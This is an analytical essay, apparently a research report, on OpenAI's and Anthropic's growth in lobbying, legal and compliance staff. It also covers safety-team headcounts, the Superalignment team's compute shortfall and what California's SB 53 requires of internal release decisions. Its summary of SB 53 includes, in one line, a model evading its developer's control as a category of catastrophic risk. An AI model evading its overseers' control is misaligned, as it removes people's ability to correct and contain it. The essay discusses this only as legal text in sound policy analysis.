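The reply is convincing for SB 53, since a law that applies only to the largest companies is a poor way to hold back small ones, but it doesn't cover everything Anthropic might ask for later. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported that Sacks repeated the capture charge on a podcast in the summer of 2026. In October he made a more specific complaint, saying that a safety bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes the draft as covering any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Computation gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold would cover more companies every year. Sacks expected the bill to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually, but he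 conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. The disagreement is therefore partly about the threshold, and a revenue exemption like the one in SB 53 would meet much of his objection.

Other critics worry that the rules for AI companies will be too weak. *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), written for the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks movement between government and business, argues that AI companies recruit former officials to win lax regulation and lucrative contracts. The communications scholar Karpf also wants regulation, and in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei,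 its chief executive, proposed slowing down.

There is good evidence that companies use policy staff to resist rules. In 2025 OpenAI and Google supported a provision in a federal bill that would have effectively barred state AI regulation, while Anthropic opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A count of policy staff would include the lobbyists on both sides. Anthropic's lobbying spending also rose steeply in 2025, while the federal government was trying to reduce regulation, so the increase is hard to explain as a cost of obeying rules.

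Even if the charge of regulatory capture is true, it reveals very little about safety researchers' authority. A company could push for strict rules to hurt its competitors and still have to obey them itself, including any that gave its testers a veto. Another could lobby sincerely and still let its chief executive overrule the testers every time. The charge does weaken policy hiring as evidence that a company cares about safety.

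Sacks's alternative to government approval is product liability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The idea is that companies will be careful if they have to pay for the harm they cause. But the cosmetic compliance programmes that worried Krawiec developed under liability rules, because courts reduced penalties for companies with the right paperwork. Liability would avoid that problem only if companies had to pay for harm however good their compliance programmes looked.

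### AI ethics staff before 2025

Technology companies had already hired people to restrain their own AI products, usually when no law required it. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, most of these people were "responsible AI" or ethics staff, who worked on problems such as biased algorithms. Researchers interviewed some of them.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) spoke to 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many described unclear accountability, incentives that rewarded other things, and leaders who responded only to outside pressure. The last finding partly supports the case for regulation, since a law is outside pressure that continues after news coverage ends.

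Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people in similar jobs and found the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan had described. The companies had ethics policies, but these often didn't affect the products. The ethics staff had a mandate but little power, and they kept meeting three obstacles. Product teams cared most about launch dates. Companies set their goals in numbers, and ethical problems were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. They had to persuade people one at a time, often at some risk to their careers.

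These samples are small, and frustrated employees may be more willing to talk. But two of the three obstacles clearly outlasted the period. The Anthropic employees who commented on the July 2026 letter also described pressure to move fast, and OpenAI reorganised its safety teams again that summer. Measurement is probably less of an obstacle for today's safety researchers. A dangerous-capability test produces a score, and a safety framework can state in advance what the company must do when a model reaches a given score. Ethics workers in 2021 who thought a product was unfair rarely had anything so definite to support their case.

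### How an office built for show can gain power

The best reply to the sceptics is that an office can change from what its founders intended. It needs staff to look convincing, and the people who apply for such jobs tend to believe in the work.

Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, followed this process in a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency formally adopted new budgeting rules, but its officials went on allocating money much as before. To appear to follow the rules, it had to hire people who could run the new system, and these people believed in it. As they gained numbers and influence, the agency began to follow the rules in practice. The study shows that this change can happen, but it covers only one public agency without competitors, so it can't show how often it does.

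Meyer and Rowan allowed for this. They thought that staff who act in good faith often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, and that there was nothing fraudulent about it. Dobbin and Sutton found that, over time, middle managers stopped describing the new departments as a response to the law and defended them on purely economic grounds. A department that managers think is good for business can survive the repeal of the law that created it. The drawback for AI safety is that a business case protects the tests customers will pay for, such as reliability checks, but might not protect a test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

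Researchers have not settled which conditions make symbolic structures effective, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on Edelman's later work, still treats the question as open. The studies so far suggest that the staff need to believe in the policy, stay long enough to reach senior positions, and find allies among managers who have their own reasons to want the office to succeed. Outside checks also seem to help, as federal compliance reviews did in the study by Kalev and colleagues.

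A compliance chief might become influential enough to delay a launch over a missing document without ever asking a researcher about the model. Researchers would share in that power if the compliance chief needed their agreement to sign anything. They would also need time to build influence. Tilcsik's officials gained theirs as their numbers grew inside one agency, and frequent reorganisations at an AI company could interrupt that process.

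## What drove the growth in lobbying, legal and compliance staff

Most supporters and sceptics of policy and compliance hiring assume that regulation caused it, though they disagree about how it affected safety researchers. This assumption is easiest to check for lobbyists, because American law requires companies to report every quarter what they spend on federal lobbying and which subjects they raised. Lawyers and compliance officers leave no comparable record. "Regulation" here can mean a law in force, a bill that might pass, or an official's decision about one company, and a company would hire different people for each.

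### Federal lobbying since 2023

The table shows the federal lobbying expenses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported. Anthropic's figures up to March 2026 come from Legilist, a database of lobbying filings. OpenAI's figures up to the end of 2025 come from Ithildin's *OpenAI*, a page on an anonymous research site, which has the fullest series. Its total of $5.01 million matches the Revolving Door Project's profile of Sam Altman, and its last figure matches OpenAI's own filing for late 2025, *Lobbying Report* (2026). OpenAI's figure for early 2026 comes from the Revolving Door Project, and both companies' figures for the second quarter come from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

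| Quarter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | $260,000 | no filing of its own |
| Q1 2024 | $340,000 | $100,000 |
| Q2 2024 | $480,000 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2024 | $430,000 | $220,000 |
| Q4 2024 | $510,000 | $250,000 |
| Q1 2025 | $560,000 | $360,000 |
| Q2 2025 | $620,000 | $920,000 |
| Q3 2025 | $920,000 | $1,010,000 |
| Q4 2025 | $890,000 | $840,000 |
| Q1 2026 | $1,020,000 | $1,560,000 |
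| Q2 2026 | $1,200,000 | $1,970,000 |

OpenAI registered as a federal lobbyist in October 2023, and Anthropic followed on 19 March 2024, according to Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024). Legis1, a legislative news service, reports that Anthropic had already been paying an outside firm, Aquia Group, since March 2023. No American law on frontier models was in force then, but politicians were discussing several. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a database entry on one outside firm's work for the company, lists a bill on AI accountability and another on how federal agencies should manage AI risks. The companies' move into federal lobbying therefore fits well with the explanation that regulation drove the growth, provided that regulation includes bills that might pass.

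Anthropic's annual lobbying spending more than quadrupled, from $720,000 in 2024 to $3.13 million in 2025, and the company spent more than that in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's rose 70% in 2025, to $2.99 million. Both still spend far less than Meta, which spent $5.99 million in the second quarter of 2026.

POGO put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter of 2026, up 23% from the previous quarter. This figure can't simply be added to the table, because it implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while the companies' own reports for that quarter total $4.42 million. POGO may have added the amounts that outside firms separately reported receiving. A company's own figure is supposed to include its payments to those firms, so adding the firms' reports counts some money twice. Legis1's total for OpenAI up to September 2025 seems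 to have the same problem. It is $5.33 million, compared with $4.12 million in the table, and the difference is close to what two outside firms had earned from OpenAI by then.

### What the filings leave out

A company's lobbying spending can rise without an increase in its number of in-house lobbyists. Legis1 counted four in-house lobbyists at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed seven, three of them new. The next quarter's filing, Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), lists the same seven, although spending had risen by 26%. The extra money could have gone to outside firms, higher salaries or more hours from the same people.

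Counts of lobbyists can overstate the number of staff a company employs. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) found that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. That total includes people at outside firms, 30 of whom worked for at least two of the six companies. Very few of the 324 can have been employees of OpenAI or Anthropic.

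Federal filings also omit work in the states, where the safety laws passed. The Revolving Door Project reports that in 2025 OpenAI paid one firm $151,250 to lobby in California and $137,500 to lobby in New York, on subjects that included SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The total is about a tenth of the company's federal lobbying spending that year. In Texas, where disclosures give a range, OpenAI's spending over 2025 and 2026 was between $898,880 and $1.69 million. Federal filings also leave out work in Europe, where OpenAI's Irish subsidiary has been in the German parliament's lobby register since April 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025).

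Lobbying filings leave out campaign money, which can be much larger. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a super PAC (a political fund that can accept unlimited donations), according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, New York Post, 2026). That is more than five times the sum of the lobbying figures in Anthropic's column of the table. Amodei himself gave another $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, 2026). OpenAI has links to a rival super PAC, Leading the Future. Anthropic also formed a conventional political action committee in April 2026, which Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes as funded by employees' voluntary contributions. The filings leave out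 advertising and public relations too, so a company could greatly expand its effort to influence politics while its lobbying total stayed flat.

### The lobbyists and their subjects

OpenAI and Anthropic both hired people who know Congress. OpenAI's in-house federal team had four members in late 2025. According to Legis1, all four had worked in Congress, including Chan Park, a former general counsel for the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Matthew Rimkunas, a former deputy chief of staff to Senator Lindsey Graham. Anthropic's three additions in early 2026 were Anthony Cimino, a former House Financial Services Committee staffer; Benjamin Merkel, who had been President Biden's liaison to the Senate; and Justin Maturo, who had just left a congressman's office.

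OpenAI's filings contain little detail about what its team did. For the last quarter of 2025, the company listed its topics as artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. It named no bills, so "artificial intelligence" could cover a safety law or a subsidy.

Anthropic's filing for the second quarter of 2026 is more specific, with 25 entries in its main section. By a rough count, six concern export controls, chips or distillation (training one model on another's answers), five concern defence and intelligence, and four concern jobs and the economy. Only two are clearly about general rules for AI, one on "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" and one on oversight, though two others are child-safety bills that could restrict chatbots. The filing doesn't show how many hours went into each subject, so one entry might have taken up half the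 quarter's work.

Curi's account of OpenAI's three state policy hires in September 2026 still provides the clearest link between hiring and regulation. The company's federal and international hires in April are harder to classify. OpenAI recruited policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) tied the moves to fights over data centres and energy as well as to a Trump administration blueprint for regulating AI.

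### Rising spending in a deregulating year

Federal safety rules do not appear to have driven the growth in lobbying. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled in 2025, even though Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI that January. *Generative Influence* (2026), a study by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, concludes that Congress had still not regulated AI in any meaningful way by early 2026. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that the White House's enthusiasm for the leading AI companies had largely displaced discussion of how to regulate them.

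Part of the growth came from companies lobbying over rules that were not yet settled. The largest percentage increase in Anthropic's lobbying series, from $360,000 to $920,000, came between April and June 2025, while Congress was considering the provision to bar states from regulating AI. Anthropic opposed the provision. Lobbying on it still counts as lobbying about regulation, even though the provision was meant to prevent state regulation.

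Companies also have reason to lobby a deregulating government, because it can offer them favourable policies. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic lobbied on Trump's AI action plan, data-centre infrastructure and a bill to give American buyers priority for chips, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, who told the Financial Times that the lobbying had been "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning a supportive industrial policy.

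Google and Meta provide a rough comparison, since they also build frontier models and faced the same debates over state laws. Their spending barely changed. Google spent $3.6 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $3.57 million in the second quarter of 2026. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (the 2026 figure is from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Issue One found that spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations rose by about $3 million between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined increase was about $3.3 million, roughly the whole rise on these figures.

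This suggests that much of the growth came from two young companies catching up with older ones. Google and Meta might have moved existing lobbyists onto AI without spending more, so the state laws may still have had an effect. But the laws alone can't explain why the two young companies' spending rose sharply while their competitors' stayed about the same.

### The Pentagon, export controls and commercial interests

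The best-documented cause of Anthropic's lobbying growth in early 2026 is its dispute with the Defense Department over acceptable uses of its models in classified settings. In February the federal government banned the use of Anthropic's tools, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Days after the designation, Anthropic hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with strong ties to the Trump administration, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic hired Ballard Partners*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Anthropic's lobbying expenses for the quarter rose 86% from the previous one. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) identified procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable use policy as the most notable new subjects of its lobbying.

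The government was punishing Anthropic for keeping restrictions on its models, and the company needed lobbyists to defend those restrictions. It would therefore be odd to count this hiring as a result of safety regulation.

Export controls are harder to classify. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic that led the company to take models offline, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes a scramble to negotiate. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, so they worked somewhat like safety regulation, but they came from an official decision about one company rather than a general law. Anthropic's filing for that quarter lists the Commerce and Treasury departments among the agencies it contacted, whereas the previous filing lists only Congress and the White House. But the controls came in the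 last month of the quarter, so they can't account for most of that quarter's spending, and Anthropic had been lobbying on chip exports since at least 2025.

Copyright is the most visible competing explanation for the growth at OpenAI. The company gives copyright a separate section in its filings, and songwriters and record labels were lobbying on the other side. Bloomberg Government found that the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers spent more on registered lobbyists in 2025 than Anthropic did. An unfavorable copyright law could restrict the data OpenAI trains on, which probably worries its executives at least as much as having to publish a safety framework.

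Data centres are another likely cause of the growth. The number of federal lobbyists citing them in filings rose from 78 in 2023 to 406 in 2025, according to a Public Citizen analysis reported by Sludge (2026). These figures cover the whole industry, and lobbyists of all kinds now work on AI. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026), which also draws on Public Citizen's work, reports that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025.

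Government sales may have mattered too. OpenAI set up a subsidiary for public-sector contracts in December 2024 and won a $200 million Pentagon contract the following June. Lobbying at $3 million a year is a small expense compared with a contract of that size. Anthropic listed procurement among its lobbying subjects, although in early 2026 it was trying to keep a customer rather than win a new one.

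The Next Web suggests that both companies also wanted a friendly reception in Washington before their planned stock listings. OpenAI filed to go public in June 2026, so this motive is plausible for the most recent quarters, but the rise started long before. Antitrust is an even newer subject. According to Gold's headline on the third quarter of 2026, the AI labs were raising it with officials.

### Influence on the California and New York laws

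OpenAI had state lobbyists before either law existed. In 2024 it paid the firm DeVeau Burr $107,750 to lobby on California bills, including SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed. It hired the firm again in 2025 while the legislature was considering SB 53. OpenAI didn't endorse that bill, but a spokesperson told The Hill that the company had held "productive conversations with California lawmakers" and was "happy with the outcome".

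The claim of influence is stronger in New York. The Revolving Door Project says OpenAI publicly took credit for aligning the RAISE Act closely with California's law, and for weakening it in the process. This fits the "reverse federalism" strategy that Curi attributes to OpenAI's Chris Lehane, which is to have large states adopt similar rules until they amount to a national standard. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI was also supporting a similar bill in Illinois.

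Lobbyists gain from claiming credit, and a watchdog that campaigns against corporate influence has its own reason to believe them. Neither identifies a clause that OpenAI wrote. Amodei's claim about the origin of SB 53's revenue exemption is more useful because it concerns a particular provision, though he too is an interested party. Hochul might have wanted to match California anyway, since two sets of rules for the same few companies would have been awkward to enforce. The companies clearly took part and liked the results. They probably changed New York's law, but how much they changed either law is unclear.

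The prospect of a law led companies to hire lobbyists, who then helped shape that law. A company's growing state policy team may therefore be part of the reason its compliance staff have so few duties to carry out. If the lobbyists removed a duty that would have given safety researchers some leverage, hiring prompted by regulation would have left those researchers worse off.

### Lawyers and compliance officers

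AI regulation clearly created a few legal jobs, such as OpenAI's counsel for the EU's AI Act and Anthropic's regulatory counsel, but these examples don't show what share of the legal departments' growth such jobs account for.

Even if California repealed SB 53, the companies would still need most of these lawyers because they have so much other legal work. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, which had a trial date in April 2026, sought at least $79 billion in damages. OpenAI and Anthropic both face copyright suits, and Anthropic took its dispute with the Pentagon to court. POGO also mentions recent civil subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission. The lawyers handle contracts as well, and a study of job postings by Epoch AI, a research group, found that some legal openings concerned data centres.

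OpenAI made its most senior compliance appointment in October 2024, when it named Scott Schools, formerly Uber's chief ethics and compliance officer, as its chief compliance officer. The AI Act had entered into force two months earlier, but its duties for general-purpose models were still ten months away, and Newsom had just vetoed SB 1047. The appointment could have been early preparation for the Act, but it could equally have been a normal step for a fast-growing company starting to sell to governments and large businesses.

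Anthropic's nearest equivalent is its Head of Integrity & Compliance, whose teams cover more than AI safety law. A planned stock listing adds financial controls and disclosure rules. Lobbying also creates compliance work. For example, OpenAI's contact address in the German lobby register is a mailbox for lobbying compliance.

### How far regulation explains each group

There is strong evidence that the prospect of regulation led OpenAI and Anthropic to start lobbying in Washington, and led OpenAI to build a state team. The evidence that it drove the growth in federal lobbying since 2025 is only moderate, because copyright, data centres, chips and government contracts were also pressing issues. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon probably contributed more to the growth in its lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than any safety bill did.

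AI laws almost certainly created particular legal posts, but the evidence that they drove most legal hiring is weak. Litigation and commercial contracts would explain a large legal department at companies of this size even without these laws.

Compliance should be the group most closely tied to regulation, since its job is to make sure the company follows rules. The case that AI safety law was the main cause of its growth is weaker than the case for regulation in general, because the known duties extend to privacy, customers' requirements and ordinary corporate law, and OpenAI appointed its chief compliance officer before SB 53 existed. AI safety law probably added to these teams, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

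## How many safety staff there are, and what the counts leave out

AI companies don't have to file reports on their safety researchers as they do on lobbying, so outsiders estimate the numbers from staff pages, job ads and publications. One 2025 estimate for OpenAI is 15 people, and one from 2026 is about 200. The company is unlikely to have hired that many safety staff in between, so most of the difference probably comes from which staff each estimate includes.

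### Counting the people

The best-known figure comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column. That was 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Olson wrote in March that investment in safety jobs looked like "a rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful models.

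Olson called this a rough estimate, and Mentat points out that nobody defined a safety job. The count of 373 overstates the number of technical safety researchers if it includes trust and safety staff, and understates the companies' safety work if it leaves out engineers who spend half the week on safety. The average also hides large differences between companies, since xAI reportedly had two or three safety staff and OpenAI about 200.

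A percentage can also fall without any change in the safety team. Days after the column appeared, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce during 2026. If it did and kept 200 safety staff, their share would fall by almost half, but they could run as many tests as before.

The estimate of 15 comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a blog post about the whole field of AI safety. The post estimates that the field had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Non-technical staff grew fivefold while technical staff doubled, which seems to suggest that policy staff are growing in number faster than researchers.

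But few of these people work for the companies. The technical list counts 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about 15% of its total. Most of the rest work at universities, charities, start-ups and government institutes. The non-technical list consists mainly of think tanks, campaign groups and public bodies such as the European AI Office. It counts 10 people doing governance work at OpenAI and 10 at DeepMind, and doesn't include Anthropic. Company lobbyists and compliance officers hardly appear in it, so the fivefold growth doesn't show how many of them the companies hired.

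The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's research, then made what the post calls "an intuitive guess". The author meant to count only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Readers suggested that some counts were too low and others too high. One thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author's figures for past years kept rising as the list improved, and inferred that the current total might be 50% to 100% too low. Some of the apparent growth since 2022 therefore comes from better counting. A staff member at one of the listed research centres, commenting on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, thought only about a quarter of the centre's 25 people worked on the governance of advanced AI.

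### Counting the job ads

In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) studied the jobs the leading companies were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

These research figures include people who make models more capable, and the study gives no separate shares for safety, legal or policy jobs. Some safety jobs, such as those in Anthropic's Safeguards team, are outside research departments. So the share of openings for safety researchers could be lower or higher than the share for research.

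The study counted 21 openings at OpenAI for work on the company's own chips, 3% of the total, which implies roughly 700 openings. Research jobs of every kind, at 7%, would number about 50. But Denain and Hutcheson warn that one ad might lead to ten hires or none, and that a team with many openings might be large and growing or might not exist yet.

Counts of job ads mislead more seriously when they combine different kinds of jobs. An unsigned website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), collected 3,156 ads from 25 companies in May and sorted them into categories. For Anthropic, it combined trust and safety, legal and compliance, and safety and alignment into what it called a compliance cluster of 91 jobs, which it reported as 21% of the company's hiring. Someone who saw only the percentage could easily mistake it for the share of jobs in safety research.

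If 91 jobs are 21% of the total, Anthropic had about 433 openings. The site's figure for finance, 43 jobs or 10%, gives nearly the same total. The three categories then look like this:

| Category | Openings | Share of about 433 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | 48 | 11% |
| Legal and compliance | 25 | 6% |
| Safety and alignment | 18 | 4% |
| All three | 91 | 21% |

Alignment and related safety research accounts for about 4% of openings, a fifth of the combined 21%. The 4% may somewhat understate the technical share, because some trust and safety jobs are technical, such as Anthropic's Cyber Harms Technical Policy Manager. If a third of the 48 trust and safety jobs were technical, the share would be about 8%. Even if all 48 were, it would be 15%, and lawyers and compliance staff would make up the rest of the 21%.

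Suppose a new law leads Anthropic to advertise 25 more legal and compliance jobs and nothing else. The combined share rises from 21% to 25%, so the company appears to be investing more in safety, even though the number of safety and alignment jobs hasn't changed and their share has fallen slightly. Merging the categories can therefore make regulation seem to strengthen safety research when it has only added legal and compliance jobs.

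The site doesn't show which ads it put in which category, so its numbers are better for illustrating the error than for measuring Anthropic's hiring. It similarly combines applied research, fundamental research and safety at Google DeepMind into one "research" category, which has 26 jobs, or 39% of openings. Six of those jobs are in safety, about 9% of all DeepMind's openings.

### Counting the publications

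A company's publications offer another way to estimate how much safety research it does. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog dating back to 2016, 86 from Anthropic's dating back to 2021, and 233 papers from DeepMind's index dating back only to 2023. An AI model, Gemini Flash 3, read each title and estimated the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke classed each item as safety or not, then fitted a curve to each company's record to estimate how the safety share changed over time.

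Anthropic's share fell clearly, while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. This surprised Finke, who had expected Anthropic to be well ahead and concluded that its reputation rested mostly on its work around 2023. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the study can't support a firm ranking.

Anthropic's decline may be partly due to posts missing from the sample. A reader pointed out that many of its safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the study didn't cover. Finke agreed that a second version should include them, and had already suggested that the company's product teams might be publishing more.

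The study probably overstates safety's share of the work on leading models at all three companies. Companies seldom publish research that would help a competitor build a better model, but they have less reason to keep safety work secret. If a company has ten people on safety and ninety on capabilities, and only the safety team publishes, all of its published research will be on safety. DeepMind's figure is also hard to compare with the others because the company publishes so much research in other sciences. The study also counts every item equally, so a short blog post has the same weight as a year's work by twenty people.

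### The promised computing power

Safety researchers need computer chips to run experiments, and they compete for those chips with the people training the next model. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

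OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, not 20% of whatever it had later. If its total computing power grew fourfold, keeping the promise in full would take only 5% of the new total. The promise was also for work on superintelligence alignment in general, rather than for one team. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its main bet but expected many teams to contribute.

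One of the sources for Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, said the company never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year. It could also have meant 1% or 2% for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth, which would have let OpenAI give the team very little until 2026 and still keep its promise. The company disbanded the team after ten months.

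About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between budgets. The sources said that executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's questions. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a later New Yorker investigation found that the team received 1% to 2% of computing power.

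Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage of computing power grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without its only member influential enough to argue for its share. A sixth source said the team had struggled for computing power from the beginning. Either way, a headcount would not have shown the shortage, because the team still had about 25 people in May 2024 but executives decided how many chips it could use.

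### Where the safety teams went

Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned two days apart in May 2024. OpenAI then told the Superalignment team's remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, he complained that the company had given the team too few resources and too little say over its work.

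OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research organisation. Critics took this as proof that it wasn't serious about safety. Holmes, another reporter at The Information, was more open to the change in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but accepted that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and more testing of models still in development, with less emphasis on theories about future ones. The risk was that the researchers would work on the next launch instead of the long-term problem OpenAI had hired them to solve.

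OpenAI later broke up two smaller teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in early 2026. AGI Readiness had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more powerful AI. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had transferred Mission Alignment's seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

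The name of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team caused some confusion. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a TechCrunch report, quoted a job ad for the company's Alignment team, whose researchers study how to make models follow human intent. But OpenAI created Mission Alignment partly to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. Its tasks also included checking that the company's operations matched that mission, so it had some connection to safety. Still, closing it removed very little technical research, and OpenAI continued to advertise for alignment researchers in 2026. Counting it as a lost safety team like Superalignment repeats the mistake in the job-ad tally.

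The disputed change to the Preparedness team in July 2026 affected technical work more directly. OpenAI told Constantin that it had separate research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. According to IT之家's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, the team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, who joined from Anthropic in February, would now concentrate on AI self-improvement. The summary also lists Achiam among recent departures, so he left only months after becoming chief futurist.

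### Checking whether the work survived

OpenAI says that people continued their safety work in other teams after these changes. That is plausible, since a company can close a department without ending its projects. The best evidence would be a record of how many former team members still worked at OpenAI a year later, what they worked on and how much computing power they had. It would also help to know whether their new managers could move them to product work when a launch was late.

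The public evidence on whether Superalignment's work continued is mixed. According to a former researcher interviewed for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman 2024), nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left OpenAI by August 2024. It is hard to believe that all the work continued after so many departures. But OpenAI clearly didn't abandon the subject, since it still had alignment researchers in 2026 and safety's share of its publications rose in Finke's study.

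*OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that several former OpenAI employees had already moved to Anthropic. When a safety researcher makes that move, the total number of safety staff at the four companies stays the same, but OpenAI loses someone who knew its models and perhaps how to get a warning to its executives.

Less information is available about Mission Alignment. OpenAI called the change routine and said the staff were doing similar work, but its spokesperson couldn't say exactly where they had gone. Those details would have been the simplest support for its explanation.

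The company has given more detail about Preparedness. Since the research leads all report to Saachi Jain, she could keep the overview that Constantin thought no single team now had. Outsiders can partly check whether the testing has survived by comparing the test reports OpenAI published alongside its models before July 2026 with those it publishes afterward. If the later reports cover the same dangers in as much depth, the testing has probably survived. The reports would not show whether the testers had kept their influence over releases.

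## What the laws require of decisions inside the company

None of the three main sets of rules for frontier models requires a company to get its testers' approval before releasing a model, although such a requirement could protect the testers' influence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to write down their safety procedures and follow them. The European Union's Code of Practice also covers how companies should divide responsibility for severe risks. Under all three, the company chooses who makes the final decision about a release.

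### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition is limited to cases where the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

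The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, two of which concern internal decisions. One is reviewing risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. The other is "instituting internal governance practices" to make sure the company carries out the framework.

That governance clause is one line long and doesn't mention researchers, a safety officer or a vote. A company could satisfy it by describing either a panel of testers who can stop a launch or a regular meeting between the chief executive and the general counsel. The ten subjects don't include the decision to start or continue a training run.

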